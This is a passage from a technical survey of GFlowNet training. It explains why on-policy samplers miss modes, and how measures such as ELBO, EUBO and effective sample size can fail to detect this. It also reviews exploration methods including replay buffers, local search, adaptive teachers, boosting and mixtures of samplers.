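Younis and colleagues tested this with up to 64 processes that sampled from the same policy and averaged their updates. With the total number of trajectories fixed at 262 million, adding processes tended to reduce the number of modes found, with or without a replay buffer. On a plant-breeding task with 1,024 best solutions, 64 processes found about 20% of them. They attribute the decline to the shared policy and propose a mixture of samplers instead. But because the total was fixed, 64 processes made only 4,000 updates,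 compared with 128,000 for two, which may explain some of the decline.

### Random actions and flatter probabilities

The simplest off-policy change is to make the sampler more random while it collects data. Bengio and colleagues did this in their molecule runs, with a random-action rate of 5%. If the rate is ε and a step has two options, an option that the policy almost never takes is still chosen with probability ε/2 during data collection. With ε = 0.1, a mode that needs N such steps appears with probability 0.05^N.

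| Avoided steps on the way | Trajectories needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 10^13 |

Raising the exploration rate ε helps only up to a point, because random actions also disrupt the steps that the policy gets right. Suppose reaching the mode takes ten steps that the policy always avoids and twenty that it always takes. The probability of reaching it is (ε/2)^10 · (1 − ε/2)^20, which is highest at ε = 2/3. Even at that rate, the mode appears about once in 200 million trajectories.

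On the chain, random actions can make the far end harder to reach. Without them, a perfect sampler stops at the far end in a third of its trajectories. With ε = 0.1, it would reach the far end in only about one trajectory in 450, because it would have to avoid a random stop at 98 middle states in a row. This may help explain why Malek and colleagues found random actions insufficient on the chain.

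Tempering instead flattens the policy by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, where T is a temperature above 1. If one of two options has probability 0.001, setting T = 2 raises it to about 0.03, so the probability of taking such an option ten times in a row rises from 10^(−30) to about 10^(−15). Unlike random actions, tempering doesn't keep every option above a fixed minimum probability, so the tempered policy becomes more certain as the original does.

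Policy networks usually end in a softmax, a function that turns their outputs into probabilities above zero, so even purely on-policy training with no added randomness formally has full support. Younis and colleagues propose a more practical criterion, which counts an object as reachable only if the sampler produces it within a given number of steps with at least some minimum probability. For a budget of n trajectories, 1/n is a natural minimum. By that standard, if reaching a mode takes ten steps that the policy avoids, a random-action rate of 0.1 leaves it unreachable on any realistic budget.

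The experiments gave mixed results. On sparse two-dimensional grids, Madan and colleagues found that a higher temperature could help trajectory balance, but trajectory balance still didn't find all the modes within a million trajectories. On the two rings, Dall'Antonia and colleagues found that raising the noise rate from 0 to 0.5 only reduced the error from 0.0017 to 0.0016. On a target with eight separate peaks, the error fell from 0.0018 to 0.0010 at a rate of 0.3, then rose to 0.0017 at 0.5.

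They saw much larger gains when generating short antimicrobial peptides. Without noise, a single GFlowNet found an average of 33 distinct peptides with high predicted activity. With a noise rate of 0.1, it found about 70,000, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 105,000. At a rate of 0.3, the average fell to about 5,000. The wide spread suggests that noise led to an early discovery in some runs, which later training built on, and did little in others.

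*Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) points out that tempering and random actions add randomness without regard to what the sampler has already learned. Its directed alternative found 60% more modes than either method or on-policy training on a task with 120-bit strings.

Using knowledge of the problem's structure can help more than adding general noise. Malkin and colleagues lowered the probability of stopping when they collected data on their 128 × 128 grid, so trajectories went further and trajectory balance converged much faster. The same change would suit the chain, but choosing it requires knowing that the missing modes lie further along.

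### Where on-policy data work well

On-policy training quickly corrects the error of producing an object too often, because an object that the sampler produces ten times too often also appears ten times too often in the data. Let q be a trajectory's probability under the sampler and p its probability under the target. Before rescaling, the coverage ratio, which divides disagreement by data, is |q − p|/q. This ratio is below 1 where the sampler gives too much probability, but has no upper limit where it gives too little.

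On-policy updates are also comparatively stable. On average, they follow the gradient of reverse KL, even when Ẑ is wrong. *Trajectory balance* (2022) showed that near the optimum, where every trajectory's log error is close to zero, these updates are less noisy than the standard reinforcement learning estimate of that gradient. On-policy training also takes slightly less computation. torchgfn can reuse the probabilities it calculated while sampling, but it must recalculate them for replayed trajectories because the policy has changed.

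These advantages are enough when the sampler can reach every mode early in training. On the space of 72,296 graphs, Atanackovic and Bengio found that on-policy training gave errors on their three tasks that were not much higher than with a constant reward, which has no separate modes to miss. On grids, Malek and colleagues found that once training had discovered all the modes, on-policy data did as well as data from a second sampler that looked for the first one's errors, so the second sampler could then be dropped.

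Results on another of their tasks also depended heavily on that discovery. The sampler writes strings of 0s and 1s, and only full-length strings that form balanced brackets, with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one, earn high rewards. At 24 bits, 16,000 samples from the on-policy sampler included 15,309 different correct strings, about twice as many as from either method with a second sampler. At 16, 32, 40 and 48 bits, it produced at most about 90.

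## How to tell whether the target has been recovered

Suppose a target has two modes, A and B, each with half the probability. A sampler reproduces A perfectly but never produces B, so its total variation distance from the target is 0.5. We can't calculate that distance directly when Z is unknown. We usually have the sampler's output, along with each object's reward and its probability under the sampler.

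We can't detect the problem from that information. A second target could contain only A, with the same rewards. The sampler would match this target exactly, and its output, rewards and probabilities would be the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two targets.

### Measures based on the sampler's own output

The usual measures start from the importance weight w = R(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the sampler's probability for x. For a sampler that builds objects in steps, the weight of a trajectory is R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ), the same ratio that VarGrad uses. If the sampler is correct, every weight equals Z. Three measures average over the sampler's output:

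- The **estimate of log Z** is the logarithm of the average weight.
- The **evidence lower bound (ELBO)** is the average log weight. It equals log Z minus the reverse KL, so it is never above log Z.
- The **effective sample size (ESS)** is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. It is 100% when all the weights are equal.

In the two-mode case, the sampler gives every object in A twice its target probability, so every weight is Z/2 and the ESS is 100%. The ELBO and the estimate of log Z are both too low by log 2, or 0.69, but nobody would notice without knowing log Z, and their exact agreement looks like confirmation that the sampler has recovered the target.

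Suppose the sampler produces B once in 1,000 samples. The true ESS is then 0.4%. But a batch of 1,000 samples with none from B would have a measured ESS of 100%, and a single sample from B would bring that down to 0.4%. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve sampling methods and found that the ESS was often either 0 or 1 on targets with several modes.

### What samples from the target add

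The evidence upper bound (EUBO) is also an average log weight, but over samples from the target. It equals log Z plus the forward KL, so it is never below log Z. The table shows both bounds for a sampler that gives B too little probability but is otherwise correct.

| B's probability | ELBO is too low by | EUBO is too high by | Chance that 1,000 samples miss B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | almost 0 |
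| 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.2 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite | 100% |

Carter, Choi and colleagues (2026) report an experiment very close to this case in *Discrete Diffusion Samplers and Bridges*. They trained samplers on a 16 × 16 Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down. The reward is higher when neighbouring spins agree, so at low temperature the target has two equal modes, one with nearly all spins up and one with nearly all down.

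The grid wraps around at the edges, so it has 512 neighbouring pairs. At the lowest temperature, each agreeing pair adds 1.2 to the log reward, so a grid with all spins up has a log reward of 614.4. If we include the grids with a few flipped spins, the log of the total reward is about 614.42 for one mode and 615.11 for both.

| Training method | ELBO | EUBO | Magnetisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
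| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 614.42 | 1,837 | 1.00 |
| VarGrad, on-policy | 614.42 | 1,726 | 1.00 |
| VarGrad with a replay buffer | 615.07 | 615.12 | 0.01 |
| Trajectory balance with a buffer and MCMC | 615.03 | 615.14 | 0.03 |

The on-policy samplers have the same ELBO as a perfect sampler for one mode, and it was the same in every run to two decimal places. But their EUBO is more than 1,100 too high. The magnetisation error shows the collapse without any target samples, because up and down are equally likely by symmetry, so the average spin should be zero.

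The ELBO can also rank samplers in the wrong order. At a higher temperature, on-policy VarGrad had a better ELBO than VarGrad with a replay buffer (309.8 against 308.6) but a worse EUBO (422.5 against 311.1). On one target with 40 modes, the only sampler that found them all had a worse ELBO (−7.1) than an on-policy sampler that missed some (−2.5).

Samples from the target are available in only a few situations. Carter and colleagues got theirs by running the Swendsen–Wang algorithm for about 16.8 million steps and keeping one in 1,024. This MCMC method flips whole clusters of spins, so it moves easily between the two modes. We can also sample directly from artificial targets, such as mixtures of bell-shaped distributions. Blessing and colleagues used twelve targets, of which the five artificial ones came with samples. The other seven came from real statistical problems and had neither samples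 nor a known Z, so for those they could report only the ELBO.

Some measures fail to detect that a sampler has missed part of the target, even when they use target samples. Blessing and colleagues also estimated Z as 1 divided by the average of q(x)/R(x) over target samples. In the two-mode case, q(x)/R(x) is 2/Z on A and 0 on B. The average is 1/Z, so the estimate is exactly Z even though the sampler misses half of the target. This may help explain why, on a target made from pictures of clothing, the methods that collapsed had the smallest errors in log Z.

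The EUBO is hard to compare between different kinds of sampler. On the clothing target, a single bell-shaped distribution had an EUBO of 939, although all its samples belonged to one type of clothing. Five of the six diffusion samplers produced a much wider range of clothing but had EUBOs above 1,100. A diffusion sampler's EUBO compares whole trajectories, so mismatches at intermediate steps raise it even if the final samples are right.

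*Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) describes the gap between the two bounds as a useful measure of fit. Subtracting one bound from the other cancels log Z and leaves the symmetric KL, which the coverage theorem limits. The gap is 0.11 in the last row of the Ising table.

### Counting modes and averaging rewards

GFlowNet papers often count the high-reward objects found during training. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) also counted those that the finished sampler still produces, in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*. Their task was to generate 14-letter RNA sequences. They classed 8,967 of the 268 million possible sequences as modes.

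| Method | Modes found in training | Modes in 100,000 final samples |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Teacher | 5,397 | 605 |
| Stable GFlowNets | 3,483 | 704 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 3,357 | 620 |
| Trajectory balance | 3,206 | 592 |
| Detailed balance | 1,990 | 499 |

Adaptive Teacher, which trains a second sampler to look for the first one's errors, found by far the most modes in training, but two other methods' final samplers produced more modes than its own did. The first column therefore measures how well a method searches, which may be all that a chemist needs. The second column is closer to measuring whether the target has been recovered, but it doesn't check whether the sampler produces the modes in the right proportions.

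da Silva and colleagues showed how badly such counts can mislead. They studied two GFlowNet variants that add reward information at each step, without requiring the flow into a finished object to equal its reward. At zero loss, these variants sample in proportion to R(x) · F̃(x), where F̃(x) is whatever final flow the network has learned. If F̃ happened to equal R in the earlier case with rewards 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

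When generating sets and multisets, the variants found many more high-reward objects than trajectory balance, and their best hundred objects had a higher average reward. However, only trajectory balance learned the target accurately. da Silva and colleagues suspect that some of the published results for these methods came from the unconstrained version.

Another measure compares the average reward of the samples with its expected value under the target, Σ R(x)²/Z. Shen and colleagues used this measure in the DNA experiments described earlier. In the small case, the expected value is 4.6. A sampler that produces A with probability 0.72, C with probability 0.28 and never B also averages 4.6, although its total variation distance from the target is 0.3.

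The usual score divides the sampler's average reward by the average expected under the target and caps the result at 100%, so a sampler that always produces A scores 100%. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, the incorrect variants scored 100% on every task, while trajectory balance scored 94% on sets, 81% on multisets and 97% on DNA sequences.

Shen and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of rewards, which is a stricter test. But a sampler that produces only A still passes it if A and B contain the same mix of rewards. A matching average reward is weak evidence that a sampler is right, though a low average is good evidence that it is wrong.

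### Comparing probabilities with rewards

We can calculate the sampler's probability q(x) for any object x, including one that it has never produced. If several trajectories lead to x, we can estimate q(x) by sampling trajectories backward from x with the backward policy P_B and averaging P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x). The expected value of this average is Σ P_F(τ) over all the trajectories to x, which equals q(x).

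Many papers report the correlation between log probability and reward or log reward on a test set. Shen and colleagues pointed out that this correlation can be perfect even when the sampler is wrong. For example, the probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 are proportional to the squared reward, so the log probability is 2 log R(x) minus a constant. Its correlation with log reward is exactly 1, but the slope is 2 when it should be 1.

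A slope of 1 isn't enough either if the test set comes from only part of the target. In the two-mode case, a test set drawn from A gives a correlation of 1 and a slope of 1.

A better check is whether log R(x) − log q(x) is the same for every object, as it must be if q(x) = R(x)/Z. If the sampler produces B 1,000 times too rarely compared with A, this difference is 6.9 higher on B than on A. The check can detect this only if the test set contains objects from both modes.

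### Testing random subsets

da Silva and colleagues turned this idea into a test called flow consistency in subgraphs:

1. Draw a small set of finished objects.
2. Calculate the sampler's probability for each, exactly or by averaging over backward trajectories.
3. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set, and do the same with the rewards.
4. Calculate the total variation distance between the two.
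5. Repeat for many sets and average the results.

The rescaling removes Z. For the sampler with probabilities 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the set {A, B} gives an error of 0 because the sampler correctly makes A twice as likely as B. The set {A, C} gives 0.13 and {B, C} gives 0.22. The average over the three pairs is 0.12, while the exact total variation distance is 0.09. The average gets closer to the exact distance as the sets get larger, and equals it when the set contains all three objects.

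If every set of the chosen size has some chance of being drawn, the expected score is zero only when the sampler matches the target exactly. An expected score of zero fixes the ratio of probabilities for every pair of objects, and those ratios determine the whole distribution.

On two tasks small enough to calculate the total variation distance exactly, the rank correlation between this score and that distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. The test was up to a thousand times faster than the exact calculation. It also correctly ranked trajectory balance above the two unconstrained variants, while mode counts and average rewards did not.

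The result still depends on where the sets come from. In the earlier example with one valuable object hidden among 1,048,576, about one in 10,500 random sets of 100 objects includes it. The expected score of a uniform sampler is therefore about 0.0001, although its total variation distance is 0.5. Even with 1,000 such sets, there is a 91% chance that none includes the object and the score is exactly zero.

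da Silva and colleagues drew their sets from batches of trajectories produced by a fixed policy. That works if the policy reaches every important mode. If it produces only A, the sampler that never produces B gets a perfect score. Their theorem limiting the exact error doesn't remove this problem, because it includes a term for the worst error over all possible sets, which the test doesn't measure.

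### Monitoring total variation distance

The training loss is a poor guide to the total variation distance. The loss can be small when the sampler misses a mode, as earlier examples showed, and Lei and colleagues proved that it can be arbitrarily large when the distance is small. For example, suppose we add an object D with reward 0.001 to the small case, and the sampler's flow to D is a million times too low. The loss on D is 191, but D holds only 0.01% of the target's probability.

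A steady loss curve can be a symptom of collapse. Lei and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss on a four-dimensional grid with 16 cells to a side. With 32 cells to a side, the spikes were smaller for trajectory balance and flow matching, because samplers trained with these objectives rarely reached more than one high-reward region.

Lei and colleagues therefore derived limits on the total variation distance from the log errors on trajectories that start from target samples. Target samples are useful here because the distance is itself an average over them:

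TV = average over x from the target of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)).

In the two-mode case, q(x)/p(x) is 2 on A and 0 on B. Points in A contribute 0 and points in B contribute 1, and the average is 0.5, as it should be.

Their method draws finished objects, takes them apart with the backward policy, and computes two quantities from the resulting trajectories. The first directly estimates an upper bound, and the second is a more cautious bound that holds with a chosen probability. They recommend the cautious bound for monitoring training and the estimate for evaluating a finished sampler.

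In their tests, Lei and colleagues drew the objects from the true target distribution. On trees for which they could calculate the exact error, the estimate stayed just above the true distance. On grids, both quantities followed the measured error but became looser on the largest grid.

They couldn't do that for the RNA task, so they drew from the 10,000 best sequences found so far. The bounds, computed with only 1,000 samples, kept falling during training, while an error measured by counting 100,000 samples had levelled off. But a bound of this kind covers only the objects in the store. If the store contained A and nothing from B, the bound could fall close to zero while the true distance was 0.5.

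### Tests with a known answer

The most reliable evidence comes from problems small enough that every probability can be calculated. Estimating the error by counting samples is less precise than it looks. Lei and colleagues' largest grid has about a million cells, and they drew 100,000 samples. They reported the sum of absolute differences between the sample frequencies and the target probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.6 by chance, since many high-reward cells would receive no samples or only one. The best methods scored 0.66 to 0.68, so the differences between them are little evidence of which is better. Trajectory balance scored 1.875 in every run, which is the score for reproducing only one of 16 equal modes.

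Larger problems need a target with known proportions. *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (2025) builds targets from separate modes with chosen weights, then raises the dimension and the distance between modes until each sampler fails. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) applies this test with two modes, 4,096 samples per run and the same number of reward evaluations for every method. If the larger mode has a weight of 2/3, chance alone shifts its measured weight by about 0.007, so an error of a few per cent is easy to detect. These artificial targets leave out other difficulties, such as modes with complicated shapes.

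For a real reward, we can search for the modes separately. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) lists them by minimising the energy from many starting points, then uses the list to check whether a run has collapsed. It reports that at some temperatures, listing the heaviest modes isn't enough. Minimisation also needs a slope to follow, so it wouldn't find the object hidden among a million.

We can also plant modes in the reward before training, without putting them in the training data or the replay buffer. After training, we calculate log R(x) − log q(x) for the planted objects and for the sampler's own output. If the average is 2.3 higher on the planted objects, the sampler typically produces them about ten times too rarely compared with the rest. This test uses samples from the sampler and known parts of the target, and it doesn't require Z. The planted modes should be about as hard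 to reach as the real ones, because easy ones would make a poor sampler look good.

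## Ways of choosing training data that reach more modes

When a test shows that a sampler misses a mode, the fix is to add trajectories that end in that mode to the training data. Random actions can supply them if the mode is only a few unlikely steps away. For more distant modes, researchers have tried replaying good objects found earlier in training, searching where the sampler's errors are large, and training several samplers that divide the target among them. Balance losses can use all of these data without importance weights.

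### Replaying earlier finds

Replay buffers have been used to train GFlowNets since the method's first years and are still common. Younis and colleagues drew half of each training batch from the current samplers and half from a buffer in their main experiments.

Plain replay, which draws past objects uniformly at random from a buffer, does little to change the mix of training data. Suppose two modes, A and B, each have a reward of 1, and the sampler produces B once in 10,000 trajectories. The buffer holds the latest 1,000 objects, and training draws one of them for every new object. Each object stays in the buffer for 1,000 draws, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked each time, so training reuses it once on average. Since this applies equally to A and B, B still makes up only one in 10,000 training objects. The buffer helps mostly while the sampler is losing B, because it still holds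 objects from an earlier version of the sampler that produced B more often.

Prioritised replay draws some stored objects more often than others. Drawing by reward doesn't favour B, because A has the same reward and fills most of the buffer. Drawing by loss favours B, since the loss is about 85 on B and close to zero on A, but the sampler has to find B first, which takes 10,000 trajectories on average. *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about prioritised replay in general.

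Later experiments are consistent with this. When Younis and colleagues removed the buffer, their methods ranked in the same order, and on a plant-breeding task the number of optima found with 64 samplers changed by only 5 to 7%, and in one case it rose. But on the Ising model, VarGrad found both modes with a buffer and only one without it. An untrained sampler on that model produces mostly-up and mostly-down grids equally often, so the buffer probably preserved a mode that on-policy training would have lost.

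### Taking known objects apart

A buffer can store just the finished object and its reward, because the backward policy can sample a trajectory to that object during training. If many trajectories lead to the object, the model trains on a variety of them, instead of only the one that first produced it.

Training objects can also come from outside the sampler. For example, a chemist could add molecules already known to bind well. When one valuable object is hidden among 1,048,576, a uniform sampler has a loss of (log 1,048,575)² = 192 on that object. If someone supplies the object, training can correct all 20 choices leading to it without a long search first.

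Mixing such data with the sampler's own output is safer. Atanackovic and Bengio found that samplers trained only on a fixed set of graphs gave far too much probability to the graphs left out. With on-policy data as well, the sampler would start to produce those graphs during training, and the loss would correct their probabilities.

### Local search

Local search, which researchers developed for GFlowNets in 2023, partly undoes an object and rebuilds it:

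1. Start from a finished object and remove its last few steps with the backward policy.
2. Build a new object from there with the forward policy.
3. Keep the new object if its reward is higher. Alternatively, use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which sometimes accepts a lower reward.
4. Repeat, then train on backward trajectories from the result.

The more choices this search undoes, the further it can reach. If an object is built from 20 binary choices in a fixed order, undoing the last four can lead to only 16 objects. To reach a mode that differs in the first choice, the search has to undo all 20, which is the same as starting again.

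When the objects are sets, the search can swap any item for another, so a mode that differs in ten items is ten swaps away. Suppose every set in between has a reward 10,000 times lower. A search that keeps only improvements will never reach that mode. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, if a swap and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the search accepts the first swap about once in 10,000 tries and then probably goes straight back. Kim and colleagues say that replay and local search mainly capture modes near those the sampler already produces, and hardly ever reach well-separated ones.

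da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, made a form of local search the main source of training data. They keep a batch of finished objects between updates. At each update they remove one component from every object, add another, and train on the detailed balance loss for the new last step. They also remove several components and train on one step from there, so that the sampler learns the earlier choices too.

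When detailed balance holds, these moves leave the target distribution unchanged. The probability of moving from x to x′ is the sum of P_B(s | x) · P_F(x′ | s) over the partly built objects s that they share. Multiplying by R(x), and replacing R(x) · P_B(s | x) with F(s) · P_F(x | s), gives

R(x) · P(x → x′) = Σ F(s) · P_F(x | s) · P_F(x′ | s).

The right side stays the same if we swap x and x′, so as much probability moves from x to x′ as moves back.

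Successive objects in a chain differ in only one component, so the batch explores slowly. da Silva and colleagues therefore replace the batch with fresh samples from the current sampler when objects differ much more between chains than within them. These restarts greatly sped up training, but they can't introduce a mode that the sampler never produces.

The main benefit of this method is speed. An ordinary sampler must evaluate its policy 128 times to build a set of 128 items, whereas this method needs a small, constant number of evaluations per update. Its lead in running time over an ordinary GFlowNet grew as set size increased from 32 to 128 items. The test compared each item's observed frequency with its exact probability under the target. Because the reward was a product of separate values for the items, the test provides good evidence of faster learning but little evidence about missing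 modes.

### Following one policy to the end

Random actions are independent from step to step, so they rarely produce a long detour. The Thompson sampling method of 2023 instead trains several policies as separate output heads on a shared network. It picks one head at random before each trajectory and follows it to the end. Each trajectory trains only some of the heads, which helps keep the policies different where data are scarce.

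Suppose a mode lies ten steps away. Nine heads take each of these steps with probability 0.01, and the tenth takes each with probability 0.5. If we pick one head at random and follow it for the whole trajectory, we pick the tenth head a tenth of the time and then reach the mode with probability 0.5^10, so we reach it about once in 10,000 trajectories. If we picked a new head at every step, the average probability per step would be 0.059, and we would reach the mode about once in 2 × 10^12 trajectories.

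If all ten heads avoid the path, the method does little better than a single policy. On the 120-bit strings, it outperformed undirected noise and on-policy training. Newer studies mostly compare other kinds of methods, so it isn't clear how it would rank today.

### A second sampler that looks for errors

The adaptive teacher trains a second GFlowNet to produce objects on which the main sampler has a high loss. For a trajectory τ that ends at x, let

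δ(τ) = log [ R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / (Ẑ · P_F(τ)) ].

This is positive when the main sampler sends too little flow along τ, and its square is the trajectory balance loss. The teacher's reward is

log R_teacher(x) = average of log( ε + w · δ(τ)² ) + α · log R(x),

where the average is over backward trajectories from x and ε is a smoothing constant. The weight w is 20 when δ is positive and 1 otherwise, so the teacher concentrates on objects that the main sampler produces too rarely. The last term, with α above zero, favours objects with high rewards. The main sampler trains on a mixture of its own trajectories, the teacher's, and replayed ones, with local search as an option.

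Malek and colleagues proposed a simpler helper in 2025, with the reward

R_helper = R(x) + λ · δ(τ)².

Suppose again that A and B each have a reward of 1, and that the main sampler sends the right flow to A but produces B only once in 1,000 trajectories. The loss is then 48 on B and zero on A. With λ = 1, the helper's reward is 49 for B and 1 for A, so a fully trained helper would produce B 98% of the time.

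The helper also has to find B, but its reward can guide it there. Suppose B is ten steps away, the sampler could stop after any step, and each stop before B also has a reward of 1. If the sampler takes each step 100 times less often than it should, the flow to the stop after k steps is 100^k times too low, and the loss there is (k · log 100)², or about 21k². The original reward stays the same all the way to B, but the helper's reward rises from 22 after one step to more than 2,100 after ten. The helper gets no such guidance towards the hidden object among a million, because a uniform sampler has no loss on any of the other objects.

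If the main sampler becomes exact, every δ is zero, and the simpler helper's target becomes the original target. The teacher's target becomes proportional to R(x)^α. With α = 0.5, the teacher would produce the objects with rewards 6, 3 and 1 with probabilities 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

Malek and colleagues compared both methods on grids with four modes. They also tested a sibling-augmented GFlowNet, whose second sampler gets extra reward for unfamiliar states. The table gives their average errors per cell, converted to total variation distances.

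| Grid | On-policy | Sibling | Adaptive teacher | Loss-guided helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.75 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.75 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.068 |

All three methods that use a second sampler found the modes that on-policy training missed. The teacher and the simpler helper differ by less than the spread across the three runs, so the results don't show that either is more accurate.

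The teacher and the helper differ in how easy they are to set up. Malek and colleagues found that the teacher often became numerically unstable when they departed from its published settings, especially on the largest grid. Their own, simpler helper worked about equally well for any reasonable λ on grids, provided the loss and the reward were on a similar scale. For causal graphs, the loss was often much larger than the reward, so they had to tune λ separately for each graph size. The helper's reward also depends on the whole trajectory, whereas a GFlowNet's target should depend only on the finished object. The teacher reduces this problem by averaging over backward trajectories.

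The helpers differed most clearly on the bracket strings. At 40 bits, the sampler with a loss-guided helper produced 7,746 different correct strings, compared with 102 for the sibling method. At 24 bits, on-policy training produced about twice as many, 15,309 against 7,770, but this lead may not be real, because nearly perfect samplers would give almost exactly those counts with 16,000 and 8,000 samples.

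A helper can be good at finding modes without making the main sampler keep them, as Lei and colleagues' RNA test showed for the adaptive teacher.

### Keeping the helper away from what is already covered

A second sampler whose reward combines the main sampler's loss with the original reward can still return to regions that the main sampler has already learned. *Avoid What You Know* tries to prevent this by setting the second sampler's target to zero on covered objects and to R(x)^β, a flattened version of the reward, everywhere else. An object counts as covered when the main sampler's flow to it is at least a set fraction of its reward (0.2 or 0.3 in the experiments).

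With a fraction of 0.3 in the two-mode case, only B remains in the second sampler's target until the flow to B reaches 0.3. At that point the main sampler produces B 23% of the time, which is often enough for on-policy training to correct the rest. The method also adjusts the weight of each sampler's trajectories in training. The main sampler's trajectories get a weight of Ẑ/(Ẑ + Ẑ′), where Ẑ′ is the second sampler's estimate of its total reward. As the uncovered reward shrinks, training gradually becomes on-policy.

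This method matched the target better than the adaptive teacher and the sibling method did on a 16 × 16 grid and two harder two-dimensional targets. It also found about ten times as many peptides with high predicted activity. But the second sampler learns from the target only which objects to avoid, and it still has to find the uncovered ones with its own, slightly randomised policy.

### Boosting on the reward left uncovered

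Dall'Antonia and colleagues train samplers one after another. After training the first, they freeze it and calculate the reward it already accounts for, R̂(x) = Ẑ · q(x). The next sampler trains on the remainder, R(x) − R̂(x). If the first sampler covers A perfectly and misses B, the second has a reward of 0 on A and 1 on B. To sample from the finished ensemble, they pick a member with probability proportional to its Ẑ and run it. If every stage succeeds, the members' flows add up to R(x), so the ensemble samples from the target.

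The loss for a new member, whose flow to x along a trajectory is f, is

( log [ (f + α · R̂(x)) / (R(x) − (1 − α) · R̂(x)) ] )².

With α = 0, the new flow must match the remaining reward. This fails when no reward remains, so the method keeps the denominator slightly above zero. With α = 1, the old and new flows together must match the full reward. This is more stable but pushes the new sampler less strongly away from covered regions. If f is 0.01 on a region that the first sampler has already fitted, the loss there is only (log 1.01)², or about 0.0001.

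Their grid tests used α = 1 and the same total number of training rounds for each ensemble. Again converting average errors per cell to total variation distances, the results without random actions were:

| Target | One sampler | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Two crescents | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Eight peaks | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Boosting worked very well when one large region was missing, but less well on the eight peaks, where a single sampler and three boosted samplers both reached 0.48 with a random-action rate of 0.3.

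The peptide results depended heavily on α. At a random-action rate of 0.3, two samplers with α = 0 found about 60,000 distinct peptides with high predicted activity, while a single sampler found about 5,000. With α = 1, two samplers found only 163. At a rate of 0.1, two samplers with α = 0 averaged 114,000, against 70,000 for the single sampler, but the runs varied so widely that this difference could easily be due to chance.

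### A mixture that divides the target

Boosting has to train its stages one after another. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis et al., October 2026) trains K samplers at the same time and uses a classifier to divide the target between them. For each object x, the classifier gives K shares, f₁(x) to f_K(x), that add up to 1. Sampler k trains on the reward R(x) · f_k(x).

Let Z_k be the total of sampler k's rewards. If every sampler matches its own target, picking sampler k with probability Z_k/Z gives x the probability

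Σ (Z_k/Z) · R(x) · f_k(x)/Z_k = R(x)/Z · Σ f_k(x) = R(x)/Z.

The totals Z_k add up to Z because the shares add up to 1. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 6, 3 and 1, and the classifier gives A to the first sampler, gives C to the second, and splits B evenly. The totals are 7.5 and 2.5, so we pick the first sampler with probability 0.75. These are the same numbers as for the left and right branches in the earlier example. The mixture produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

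The proof holds for any shares, so a poor classifier doesn't bias the result. But it assumes that every sampler reaches its own target. If the second sampler never finds C, it learns a total of 1.5 instead of 2.5, and the mixture produces A twice as often as B and never produces C, just like a single sampler that misses C.

The classifier learns to predict which sampler produced each object, so each sampler gets a larger share of the reward for objects that it already produces more often than the other samplers do. This makes small differences between the samplers early in training grow. In a second version, each sampler also sends up to 128 of its 1,024 trajectories at each update to samplers that are a better match according to the classifier.

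Younis and colleagues compared both versions against independent samplers and against data-parallel training, the earlier set-up in which all processes share one policy. Each method again had 262 million trajectories in total. On two grids with structured rewards, data-parallel training and independent samplers lost up to nine-tenths of their coverage as the number of samplers grew, while the exchange version kept its coverage.

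On the plant-breeding task with 64 samplers, the exchange version found 39% of the 1,024 optima, independent samplers found 31%, and data-parallel training found 20%. The mixture without exchange did no better than independent samplers. All the methods made the same number of updates per sampler, so this comparison is fairer than one between 2 samplers and 64.

The absolute numbers are less impressive, because scoring every possible plant would have found all the optima with 0.4% of the budget. A plant in this task has 20 positions with two options each, which gives 1,048,576 possible plants. The optima also differ in reward, so the ones that weren't found may hold little of the target's probability. The experiment compares ways of searching, but it doesn't measure how well the mixtures matched the target.

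A separate test with four samplers checked the proportions in which modes were sampled, using a grid with 1,024 equally rewarded modes. Each sampler covered only some of the modes, but their weighted mixture gave all 1,024 nearly equal probability.

Adding more samplers didn't help on a ten-dimensional grid with 1,023 isolated spikes among 10^12 cells. Dividing the target among samplers is useful only once one of them can reach a spike. Only an evolutionary method found every spike, with populations of up to eight policies. It randomly mutates the policies and passes their best finds to one learner. The mutated policies were almost deterministic, and 1,024 samples from one of them ended in only two cells. This repetition wastes most of the samples, but being nearly deterministic may help a policy follow a long path that a more random one would leave.

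The advantage of the mixture also depends on the loss. With subtrajectory balance, all the methods were within 7% of one another on one structured grid with 64 samplers. With detailed balance, the exchange version did worst on that grid. On a simpler grid with up to 16 samplers, it found 17 to 51 modes while the others found 95 to 229.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Extra networks | Main extra work |
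|---|---|---|
| Replay | none | recalculating probabilities for stored objects, with no new reward calls |
| Local search | none | partial rebuilding, with a reward call for each new object |
| Thompson sampling | extra output heads | training several heads |
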